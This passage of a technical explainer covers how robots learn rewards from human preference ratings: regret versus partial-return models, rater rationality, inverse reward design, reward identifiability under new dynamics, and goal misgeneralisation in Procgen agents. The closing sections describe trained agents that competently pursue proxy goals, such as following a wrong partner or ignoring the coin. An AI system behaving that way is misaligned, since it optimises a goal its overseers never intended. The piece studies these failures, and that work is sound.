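$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big),$$

which is the best total available at the start, minus what the robot earned in the clip and could still earn afterwards.

Knox and his co-authors illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The table adds invented penalties of 100 for a crash and 5 for a scrape.

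| Clip | Best total at the start | Reward in the clip | Best total at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Under partial return, a rater has a 0.993 probability of preferring the car that is about to crash. Under regret, the rater is almost certain to prefer the escape, as most people probably would.

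The two rules give identical probabilities if the dynamics are deterministic and both clips start in the same state and run until the task ends. Comparing whole runs would therefore remove much of the problem, but the raters in the round room saw only 25 of the 75 steps.

The regret rule also relies on a demanding assumption, that raters recognise the best behaviour when they see it. This is reasonable for a car and a wall, but less so for a four-legged robot's gait, because few people know what the best available step would have been.

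### What people chose in a delivery game

To find out which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues recruited raters online and taught them a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50. Each move subtracts 1 or 2 points, a coin adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1. The raters learned these values as sums of money and then compared clips that were each three moves long. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

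They measured how well each rule predicted the choices using cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. Guessing at random gives 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, so regret described the choices better, although neither rule predicted individual choices very well.

A more flexible formula, with separate weights for the parts of regret, reached 0.55. If the reward within the clip has a weight of 1, people gave the value of the end state a weight of 0.94 and the value of the starting state a weight of −0.53. Those two weights would be 1 and −1 under the regret rule, and both would be zero under partial return. People looked ahead almost as much as they would under the regret rule, but adjusted only about half as much for a bad starting position. Raters like these would give a robot a somewhat lower rating for starting beside a hazard, even if it then did everything right.

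The choice of rule also affected the policies. The researchers trained reward models on the human comparisons under each rule and scored the resulting policies on a scale where random movement gets 0 and the best policy gets 1. Both rules led to nearly perfect deliveries when the models were trained on all the comparisons, but the regret rule did so more often when they were trained on small sets.

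The full set included some clips in which the delivery ended before the clip did, which the researchers had added to help partial return. Without those clips, regret still scored 0.999, but partial return scored −12.7, far worse than moving at random. Adding a constant to the reward for every step leaves comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged. But if the constant turns a penalty of 1 per step into a reward of 1, the best plan is to drive around forever without delivering anything. This error could not show up in the round room, where every episode lasts 75 steps, but it could in a building where the robot's run ends when it reaches a shelf or falls down a staircase.

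For a cleaner comparison, the researchers simulated raters on 100 random maps, generating ratings with each rule and then learning from them using the same rule. With 30 comparisons, regret led to near-optimal behaviour on 83 maps, compared with 73 for partial return. With 3,000, regret did so on 96 maps and partial return on 91. The researchers also mismatched the rules. Wrongly assuming partial return, as is usual, did less damage than wrongly assuming regret.

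The case for regret is stronger when outcomes depend on chance. In one simulated test, entering a risky square had an equal chance of winning 100 or losing 1,000. A rater who looks only at what happened prefers a lucky gamble to a safe route, and a safe route to an unlucky gamble. That order would be the same if the loss were 10, so the program can't learn from it how bad the gamble is. Partial return ratings without noise led to near-optimal behaviour in none of ten grid worlds, while regret ratings did so in all ten. Some randomness in the choices made partial return work in this test, because how often each option is chosen then reflects the size of the difference between them. Randomness did not help when the gamble could win 1,000 or lose 50.

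### Why the usual assumption works so often

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why many systems that assume the partial return rule succeed, even if people's choices fit that rule poorly. Both the partial return and regret rules add up a value for each step and compare the totals, but partial return uses the reward while regret uses the optimal advantage. So if raters judge by regret and the program assumes partial return, the program learns the optimal advantage and uses it as the reward.

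In an unchanged environment, this mistake can be harmless. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero and all others are negative, so an agent can get at most zero in total, and only by taking the best action every time. The best policies are therefore the same as under the true reward. They may be easier to learn, because the agent finds out immediately whether an action was good instead of waiting for the consequences. In simulations on 100 maps, agents learned faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward.

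A learned advantage is only approximate, so its highest value in a state may not be exactly zero. The researchers traced the resulting problems to loops, which are paths that return to where they began. If the advantages around some loop add up to a positive number, the agent can circle it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will always end the run, even when it should continue. Where a fall also ends the run, an agent that loses too much on every step may do better by falling early than by taking a long safe route.

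Treating the learned advantage as a reward, instead of choosing the action with the highest advantage, changed performance in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those 75, the change went in the direction predicted from the loops. This is good evidence that the mistake often does little harm, but the grids had at most ten squares and the simulated raters followed the regret rule. Extending clips past the end of a run, with zero reward for the extra steps, reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

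Research on safe skills already relies on this result. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) learn skills from many people's ratings and note that maximising the mistaken reward still gives an equivalent optimal policy. That holds for the environment where people gave the ratings.

### A junction with a hazard on the right

The advantage of an action depends on what happens after it, so a function that approximates the advantage has the training environment's hazards and physics built into its scores.

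Suppose a robot reaches a junction where a left and a right corridor of equal length lead to the same exit. Both corridors are too narrow to turn round in. Two squares of the right corridor are hazardous, and crossing each one carries a penalty of 1. A sensor detects any hazard directly beneath the robot, and the reward model receives this reading and the robot's position.

The best possible total from the junction is 0, which the robot gets by going left. Going right leads to a total of −2, so its advantage is −2. Once the robot is in the right-hand corridor, it can only drive on, so crossing the hazard is the best action available and has an advantage of 0. A rater who judges by regret therefore blames the turn, not the crossing. If the program assumes partial return, its reward model learns to score "right" at −2 and hazardous floor at 0.

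Now someone moves the hazard to the left-hand corridor and trains a new policy on the old reward model. The reward model still scores "right" at −2 and "left" at 0, so the robot goes left and crosses both hazardous squares. Unlike the robot in the round room, this one can sense the hazard in its new place, but the reward model gives that reading no weight.

Reward shaping looks similar but does not have this fault. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999, adds a term to the true reward for each actual transition:

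$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. If $\Phi$ is the old $V^*$, the shaped reward equals the optimal advantage in the old building, as Knox and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper. At the junction and throughout the left-hand corridor, $\Phi$ is 0. In the right-hand corridor, it is −2 before the old hazard, −1 halfway across and 0 after it. The table shows the scores once the hazard has moved to the left.

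| Scores used in training | Route | Turn | Two squares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned advantage | Left, now hazardous | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned advantage | Right, now clean | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Shaped reward | Left, now hazardous | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Shaped reward | Right, now clean | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The shaped reward also subtracts 2 for turning right, but it adds the 2 back as the robot drives over floor that is now clean. The learned advantage never adds it back, because it is a fixed score based on the turn's old consequences.

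A change in physics would cause the same problem. On a dry floor, driving straight along a ledge might be the best action and have an advantage of 0. On ice the robot may slide off, but the learned score for driving along the ledge stays at 0. Knox and colleagues mention in their 2023 paper that reward functions generalise better when the dynamics change, but they do not test this experimentally.

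In their 2022 study, Knox and colleagues took rewards learned from the human comparisons on one delivery map and used them to train policies on 100 other maps with the same true reward. Rewards learned with the regret rule failed less often for some training set sizes, but no difference between the rules was statistically significant.

This result seems to differ from the junction example probably because these reward models were weighted sums of a few features, such as hitting a sheep or collecting a coin. Such a model can't attach a penalty to turning right at one particular junction, so it can store little about the consequences of actions on the old map. A neural network that receives the robot's position and action can store much more. The result is therefore encouraging for reward models with simple, well-chosen inputs, but it provides little evidence about the networks that most skill-learning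 methods use.

Fitting the reward under the regret rule would separate the reward from its consequences. But the program must then work out how well the best policy would do for every candidate reward, which takes a lot of computation. In the delivery game, the researchers approximated this with a stored collection of policies for about 70 other reward functions. Lin and Brown use contrastive preference learning, which also assumes regret but learns a policy directly from the comparisons. This avoids the extra computation but leaves no reward model for training a new policy in another building.

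### Teaching raters the assumed rule

Raters can also be trained to choose in the way the formula assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. They taught one group of ten people to compare clips by partial return and another ten by regret, while a control group learned neither. Both trained groups' choices fitted the intended rule better than the control group's did. Reward models learned from the regret group more often led to near-optimal behaviour. Those from the partial return group did comparatively poorly, so better agreement with the formula does not guarantee a better reward model.

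The researchers then taught the rules in the delivery game but collected ratings in a different one, about a spaceship. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. People in the regret group reported more difficulty concentrating and following the rule, and the researchers suspect these participants were tired. A simpler intervention, rewording the question that raters answer, had significant effects only for some rules in some settings.

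Partial return is easier to teach, but a rater who follows it should prefer the car that is about to hit the wall. The label would match the formula, but the program would learn about the danger only if another clip showed the crash.

Much of the newest work on preference models concerns chatbots. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people's feedback is better understood as regret than as reward, and builds a training method on this. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) lists a wrong preference model as a separate problem from noisy labels, and cites a 2025 method for handling it in language models. These results may not transfer to robots. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, most language model training treats each reply as a single decision, in which case the regret and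 reward models hardly differ. A clip of a robot contains many decisions, and their consequences may come after the clip ends.

### Misjudging how consistent raters are

Even with the right rule, the program has to assume how reliably raters follow it. The usual way to express this is a coefficient $\beta$, often called the rationality coefficient:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

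At $\beta=0$ the rater picks at random, and at large $\beta$ the rater almost always picks the clip with the higher total reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the common model sets $\beta$ to 1, and that ratings alone cannot determine the true value. Doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward gives the same probabilities.

Halving every score matters in HaSD because the learned reward competes with the diversity reward. It would make no difference to an agent that maximises only the learned reward. In the earlier example, the detour earned more total reward only if it scored more than 5 units above the hazard crossing. Suppose the true gap is 10 but the raters are hurried and choose with $\beta=0.4$. A program that assumes $\beta=1$ reproduces their choices by learning a gap of 4. Unless something rescales the scores, the robot now gets more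 total reward for crossing the hazard, although the raters' values haven't changed.

Overestimating raters' consistency is generally worse than underestimating it, according to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022). They proved that if a person never errs, the true reward fits the answers as well as any other, whatever level of consistency, $\beta$, the program assumes. But if the person makes a mistake, the probability of the mistaken answer under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises.

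A program might have to choose between two reward functions, a correct one that puts the detour 2 units above the crossing and another that treats them as equal. If the program assumes $\beta=1$, it needs three correct answers to offset one slip. At $\beta=5$, it needs fourteen. A program that overestimates how reliable its raters are can therefore let a few slips outweigh a mostly correct record.

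The researchers also estimated $\beta$ by asking for feedback on rewards they already knew. In simulated grid worlds, five answers on each of four known rewards worked about as well as knowing the true $\beta$. In a study with seven people, this calibration helped when they steered the agent with slippery controls. It made no difference for comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. Real clips of legged robots may be harder to judge than paths on a small grid, so the comparison result doesn't show that $\beta=1$ is safe for those clips.

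Adjusting $\beta$ handles random error better than it handles bias. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrations from short-sighted people, fitting $\beta$ improved the learned reward. It did not help when the simulated people overestimated the chance of a good outcome. A rater with that bias might approve a fast turn near a staircase because a slip seems unlikely.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found that a person's biases did much more damage when the program modelled them wrongly than when it modelled them correctly. In its example, a short-sighted person walks towards a nearby reward without seeing a better one further away, and the program wrongly concludes that the distant reward is worth little.

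*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes giving each comparison its own $\beta$, set lower where bias is likely, so that unreliable answers count for less. The paper applies this to language model outputs. For skills, the program could put less weight on comparisons where a pillar blocks the view or the clip ends just before a turn, provided someone knows beforehand which clips mislead raters.

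## What ratings leave open about unseen conditions

Even if raters never misjudge a clip, and the program assumes the right preference model and has unlimited ratings, the reward it learns can be wrong in a new building. This is because several rewards may fit every rating from the old building but disagree about the new one. The ratings then leave the reward underdetermined, or only partially identifiable.

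This can happen in two ways. The new building may contain something the old one lacked, such as a kind of floor that no rater ever saw. Or everything in it may be familiar but the odds may be different, so that a step that rarely ended in a slip in the old building usually does in the new one.

### A floor that was missing from training

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies missing features in rewards that an engineer writes by hand. In its example, an engineer named Alice expects her robot to encounter grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward that sends it quickly to a target and favours dirt over grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that simply maximises the reward may drive straight into it.

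Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating the written reward as evidence about the reward that Alice intended. They assume that a route's reward is a weighted sum $w^\top \phi$, where $\phi$ counts how much of each terrain the route crosses. Alice wrote the weights $\tilde w$, but she may have meant some other weights $w$. If she is reasonably competent, she probably wrote weights that lead to good behaviour on the training map, as judged by the weights she meant. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the robot's updated beliefs about $w$:

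$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average terrain count of a robot that follows Alice's reward on the training map, $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at writing rewards, and $P(w)$ is the robot's prior belief about $w$. The term $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written, using the behaviour each would have produced on that map.

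The training map has no lava, so the lava count is zero in all of these behaviours and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and $Z(w)$. If the robot's prior beliefs about the separate weights were independent, it learns nothing about lava from Alice's reward, although it learns a good deal about grass and dirt. Likewise, if no clip contains lava, every possible lava weight predicts the raters' choices equally well.

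The robot still has to choose a route. In a made-up example, it loses 1 point for every step. A short route takes 8 steps, two of them on lava, and a detour takes 12 steps on familiar floor. The robot treats three possible values for each lava square as equally likely.

| Extra reward per lava square | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 2 | −12 |
| 0 | −8 | −12 |
| −5 | −18 | −12 |
| Average | −8 | −12 |
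| Worst case | −18 | −12 |

A robot that maximises average reward takes the short route, as it would if lava were known to be harmless, while one that compares worst cases takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore chose worst-case planning. Their program samples weights from the posterior and searches for the route with the highest worst-case reward across that sample.

Picking the most pessimistic weights separately at each step worked better than picking one set for the entire route, probably because no single set then has to be pessimistic about every terrain at once. The candidate rewards also need a common zero, because adding a constant to one candidate can change which candidate looks worst, even though it changes nothing for a robot that maximises that candidate alone. If the starting position counts as zero under every candidate, a very uncertain robot tends to stay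 where it is. Measuring rewards relative to the average terrain of the training run worked best, though the researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

### How the cautious robot did

The researchers tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. They counted the runs in which the robot entered lava.

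In the easiest version, the robot had a lava sensor that had never fired in training. The cautious robot went into lava much less often than one that optimized the written reward literally. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed in the test. Correlated features like these mislead reward models.

A harder version had no lava sensor. Each square produced 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain. The researchers fitted the written reward to 1,000 sample readings of grass, dirt and target squares. The cautious robot did about as well as before, because rewards that penalised lava-like readings were as consistent with the evidence as the one Alice had written.

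Both robots did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it had to label each lava square as one of the three, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one of them a target. A reward model that receives only such labels has the same weakness, because the classifier may already have labeled a new kind of floor as a familiar one.

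*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of caution in a grid world with one tile of unknown reward. An expert's demonstration is consistent with both crossing the tile and going round it. When the program plans using the average reward, crossing is worth 8.0 and going round is worth 5.2, so the robot crosses. When it subtracts two standard deviations to allow for uncertainty, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the robot goes round.

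A cautious robot misses out on anything good that it has never seen. In the example with two routes, if lava squares turned out to be worth +5 each, the robot would score 14 points less by taking the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid even "a giant pot of gold", and suggest that it use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

While an agent is still learning skills, caution also discourages the exploration that the diversity reward is meant to encourage. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that a penalty based on squared uncertainty can suppress exploration too early, and uses a milder penalty.

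The method also needs at least one candidate reward that is close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only weighted sums, and if the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those would express what Alice wanted. Another remedy, from *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), is for the designer to write a separate reward for each of several training environments, which the program combines into one posterior. If one of those environments contained lava, the designer's reward for it would provide evidence about the lava weight.

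### The same average under different odds

A reward can also be ambiguous when nothing is missing from training. Suppose a robot slips with probability 0.1 when it takes a step across a slippery patch. One reward gives −10 if the robot slips and 0 if it doesn't. Another gives −1 whether or not it slips, so both average −1 for the step.

In the new building the patch is wetter, and the robot slips with probability 0.8. Crossing now scores an average of −8 under the reward that penalizes slips, but still −1 under the flat reward. Suppose a detour scores −3 under either reward. In the old building, crossing scores higher than the detour under both rewards. In the new one, the detour scores higher under the reward that penalizes slips, but a robot maximizing the flat reward still crosses, despite the higher risk of slipping.

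Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this ambiguity $S'$-redistribution. It arises when the reward $R(s,a,s')$ depends on the next state $s'$ as well as on the current state and action. Any change that moves reward between the possible next states is a redistribution if it preserves the average

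$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s')\big].$$

They proved that this leaves the reward almost completely unconstrained under new dynamics. Whatever average is chosen for each action whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward has those averages in the new environment and still matches the true reward's averages in the old one.

The slippery patch shows why. Let $x$ be the reward for slipping and $y$ the reward for staying upright. To average −1 in the old building and, say, +6 in the new one, they must satisfy

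$$0.1x + 0.9y = -1, \qquad 0.8x + 0.2y = 6.$$

The solution is $x = 8$ and $y = -2$, which rewards the robot for slipping. Nobody would write such a reward on purpose, but a program that learns only each action's average reward can't rule it out.

### What each kind of feedback settles

Whether a program learns more than averages depends on the type of feedback. Skalse and colleagues worked out what several types cannot determine in one environment, even with unlimited data from people who follow the assumed rule exactly. The last column of the table applies their results to the choice between a penalty of 10 per slip and a flat penalty of 1.

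| Feedback | What stays open | Separates the two charges? |
|---|---|---|
| Watching an agent that always acts optimally | Nearly everything except which actions are best where it goes | No |
| Watching an agent that makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | How each average divides among outcomes, and potential-based shaping | No |
| Comparing whole runs, with Bradley-Terry noise | Some potential-based shaping, and rewards for unreachable transitions | Yes |
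| Comparing clips of any length, with Bradley-Terry noise | Only rewards for transitions that are impossible in training | Yes |
| Comparing clips without any noise | At least the overall scale, and sometimes everything but the order of the rewards and which are zero | It shows that slipping is worse, but not always by how much |

An optimal agent crosses the patch under both rewards, so watching it can't distinguish them. Watching an agent that makes occasional mistakes doesn't help either, because those mistakes depend on the same averages. Comparing clips does help, because the rater sees whether a slip occurred. If two clips are identical except that one contains a slip, a rater who applies a penalty of 10 per slip prefers the clean clip with probability 0.99995, compared with 0.5 under the flat penalty.

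The result for clips is stronger than what a real rating session can establish. The proof compares single steps with an empty clip, which fixes the exact reward for each step. Real raters usually see two clips of equal length, so they can't detect a constant added to every step's reward. They can still compare a slip with a clean crossing, but only if some clips show slips. The robot never slips in the round room, so people can't determine the reward for slipping from clips recorded there, however many they compare.

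Raters who never make mistakes can be less informative than raters who do, because perfectly consistent choices may show only which outcome is worse, not by how much. This was the case with the gambles that Knox and colleagues simulated. Other comparisons can sometimes show how much worse an outcome is. If a detour has a penalty of 3, asking whether one slip is worse than two detours distinguishes a slip with a penalty of 10 from one with a penalty of 4, provided the environment allows that comparison.

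The benefit of comparisons also depends on raters judging outcomes. A rater who judges by regret may consider crossing a sound decision at these odds and not penalize the robot for slipping. The optimal advantage depends only on average rewards, and Skalse and colleagues list it as unchanged by redistribution. Ratings based on the optimal advantage would therefore bring the ambiguity back.

Many reward models score only the current state and action, $\hat r(s,a)$. Skalse and colleagues note that this rules out redistribution, because the reward can no longer vary with the next state. This helps only if the true reward doesn't vary with the next state either. If the state records that the robot is lying on the floor, the model can penalise that state wherever it occurs. But if the state omits the slip, the model has to give the crossing one score for both outcomes, a compromise based on how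 likely a slip was in the old environment.

They also proved that combining two kinds of feedback leaves less undetermined than either alone, provided each settles something the other does not. Most kinds of feedback leave similar gaps when collected in a single environment, so they suggest collecting data in several.

### How much the disagreement can cost

Skalse and colleagues ask whether the remaining candidates are equivalent for the intended use. That is a yes-or-no question, and two rewards can differ without causing much harm. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the harm instead. They collect all the rewards that fit the feedback into a set $\mathcal R$ and choose the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest:

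$$\min_\pi \max_{r \in \mathcal R}\big[J^*(r;p') - J^\pi(r;p')\big].$$

Here $J^\pi(r;p')$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$ and the new dynamics $p'$, and $J^*$ is the best possible return. The result also measures how uninformative the feedback is for the job. If it is too large, someone has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

If the robot must commit to one route and only the two plausible penalties are considered, crossing the wetter patch loses up to 5 points compared with the better route, and the detour loses up to 2, so the detour is the better choice. If the set also includes the odd reward that gives 8 points for a slip, the detour's largest loss rises to 9, because the robot would miss an average gain of 6 and lose 3 by taking the detour. That is more than crossing's largest loss of 5, so the rule now recommends crossing. Minimizing worst-case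 loss is not always the more careful rule, because it counts missed opportunities as well as damage. The worst-case planning in Lavaland would still choose the detour.

One informative comparison helps more here than a cleverer planning rule. If a rater strongly prefers the clean crossing to the slip, both the flat penalty and the reward for slipping become implausible, and the detour gives up no reward under the remaining hypothesis. Lazzati and Metelli include planning under new dynamics in their framework, but their algorithm only estimates how strongly someone prefers one policy to another.

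### Moved walls and disabled legs

Experiments with rewards learned from demonstrations show both what can carry over and what can't. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method called AIRL. It trains a discriminator to tell an expert's steps from the agent's, and it trains the agent to make its steps pass for the expert's. The score inside the discriminator has the form

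$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The part with $h$ can absorb potential-based shaping, including the value that each place had in the training environment. After training, only $g$ serves as the reward. Because it depends on the state alone, it can't store which action was best there under the old dynamics.

Fu and colleagues proved that if the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment's states are sufficiently connected, a state-only reward that explains the optimal behaviour equals the true one up to a constant. It therefore works under any dynamics. Conversely, they proved that when the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward that works under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

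In each transfer test, the researchers learned a reward in one environment and used it to train a new policy in another. The first test used a small maze in which a moving point had to go left around a wall. After learning the reward, they moved the wall so that the only way past was on the right. The new policy reached the goal consistently only when AIRL had learned a reward that depended on state alone. Rewards that also depended on actions encouraged the agent to follow its old route, which the wall now blocked.

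For the second test, they learned a reward from a four-legged Ant that ran forwards, then disabled and shrank its two front legs. The average scores over five runs were:

| What the researchers carried over to the disabled Ant | Score |
|---|---|
| The true reward, with a new policy | 315.5 |
| AIRL's state-only reward, with a new policy | 130.3 |
| A policy copied from the expert, with no new training | −58.8 |

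The copied policy didn't move the Ant forward at all. With AIRL's reward, the Ant learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. The learned reward evidently contained something useful about the goal, though the Ant scored well under half of what it did with the true reward.

Other altered bodies gave mixed results. In *oIRL* (2020), an Ant with one shortened leg scored 134.3 using AIRL's reward, but an Ant with legs twice as long scored −11.6. The training algorithm also matters. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly when learned with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and better when learned with another algorithm, PPO.

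A reward based only on states can also leave out things that matter. Fu and colleagues found that such a reward led to a score of 891.9 on an unaltered half-cheetah, compared with 1,839.8 when the reward could also depend on actions. If a rater objects to violent movements, a reward model that excludes actions could account for that objection only if the state recorded their effects.

These rewards were learned from demonstrations, not ratings. Comparisons can in principle determine more about the reward, so a reward model trained on them might transfer better, but this was not tested. The tests also scored reaching a goal or moving forward, so a new gait could score well on either measure while hitting the floor hard at every step.

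### Choosing the conditions to observe

Feedback from a second set of dynamics can remove the ambiguity that one set leaves. If people's behaviour reveals that crossing the patch averages −1 when the chance of slipping is 0.1 and −8 when it is 0.8, then

$$0.1x + 0.9y = -1, \qquad 0.8x + 0.2y = -8,$$

and the only solution is $x=-10$ and $y=0$. The program has recovered the charge for slipping without anybody comparing a slip with a clean crossing.

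Earlier proofs show that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to infer a transferable reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) build on these proofs and ask which dynamics to choose when demonstrations are hard to collect. Their program first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn. It then picks the environment expected to reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that matter in the other environments.

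One test of the method used sets of 100 random mazes with three possible goals. A version that skipped the opening round did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. It often chose mazes in which every goal was walled off. In those mazes the simulated expert wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary squares.

In another test, the program's ten training environments differed from one another by varying amounts. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers measured the largest loss of return over 1,000 unseen environments. The loss was 0.126 when the program chose the environments for the demonstrations, 0.196 when it rotated through them, and 0.244 when all the demonstrations came from one environment. When the training environments all differed by about the same amount, choosing helped much less (0.029 against 0.032 for rotating), but using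 only one was still far worse, at 0.182.

Villin and colleagues also proved a bound on the loss in a new environment. One part of the bound shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other depends on aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the training environments reveal. Reducing this second part requires adding a different environment, because more demonstrations from the same ones don't reduce it.

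The experiments used small environments, simulated experts, and rewards that were weighted sums of known features, so the numerical results may not carry over to legged robots. The advice about where to spend effort transfers more easily. Changing the friction in a simulator takes little work compared with collecting human judgements. If every clip comes from a dry floor where the robot never slips, a few comparisons from an icy floor can determine how much slipping should count in the reward, which thousands more from the dry floor could not.

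## Skills that pursue a different goal in a new environment

Even if the ratings determine the correct reward for every situation in the new building, the robot may still do the wrong thing there, because a reward shapes a policy only during training. In the earlier example, all the safe routes in training led north-east, so a network that takes safe routes and a network that drives north-east earned the same reward. The network's built-in tendencies and chance determine which of the two training produces.

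### Getting stuck and going to the wrong place

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two very different failures in one simulated agent. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. In training, an expert program often travelled with it and visited the spheres in the right order, so the agent learned to follow the expert.

When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This is a capability failure, because the agent no longer did anything sensible. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around every obstacle and repeatedly collected penalties. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent had been rewarded only for visiting the right sphere next, never for following anyone. The agent even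 received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to detect that something was wrong.

Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1 in this test, while following the bad partner earned much less than zero. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that pursuing the wrong goal competently can be more dangerous than incompetence. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. It may also be harder to spot, since people notice a robot stuck against a wall sooner than one that drives smoothly to the wrong place. Incompetence is sometimes worse, though. A heavy legged robot that loses its balance at the top of a staircase is more dangerous than one that walks steadily to the wrong shelf.

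### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically. Each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, unless they note otherwise. The levels varied widely, but in each game the researchers kept one regularity during training and broke it in the test.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only way to score. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies on the way.

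The researchers then trained other agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and doing it in more levels helped further.

An agent that runs to the end of a level sometimes hits the coin by accident, so the researchers also worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. The agent trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than that, which suggests that the coin influenced it somewhat. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost no influence, since their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. In their version, scattering the training coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

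Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in three maze games.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with shapes | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chests |

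An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the regularity in training is imperfect. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In Keys and Chests, only opening a chest earned a reward, but chests were plentiful in training, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. The agent had apparently learned to value collecting keys, which was only a step toward the goal. Sometimes it even spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory.

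Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralisation has two prerequisites. Training must be varied enough for the agent to become robustly competent, and it must contain a proxy, meaning a different goal that matches the intended one in training but not in use. Almost every practical task meets both conditions. So practising on many floor plans may make a robot's skill more reliable without correcting the skill's goal. For example, if the safe route leads north-east on every floor plan, adding more such plans gives the robot more practice at driving north-east.

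### When a hazard moves into an approved route

The distinction is harder to draw for a skilled robot on a changed floor than it is in the games. Suppose a robot has learned to run east because the approved route led that way, and someone then moves a hazard into the route. If the robot runs straight across the hazard without stumbling, it is clearly competent, but whether it has the wrong goal depends on what it can sense and on how the reward model scores the crossing.

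| What the robot senses | Reward model's score for the crossing | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own position | High | Missing information |
| Its position and nearby hazards | High | The reward model |
| Its position and nearby hazards | Low | The policy |

The round room is an example of the first row, and the room with dark hazards of the second. Only the bottom row is a clear case of goal misgeneralisation, because the reward is right and the robot runs east even though it has the information and the ability to go around.

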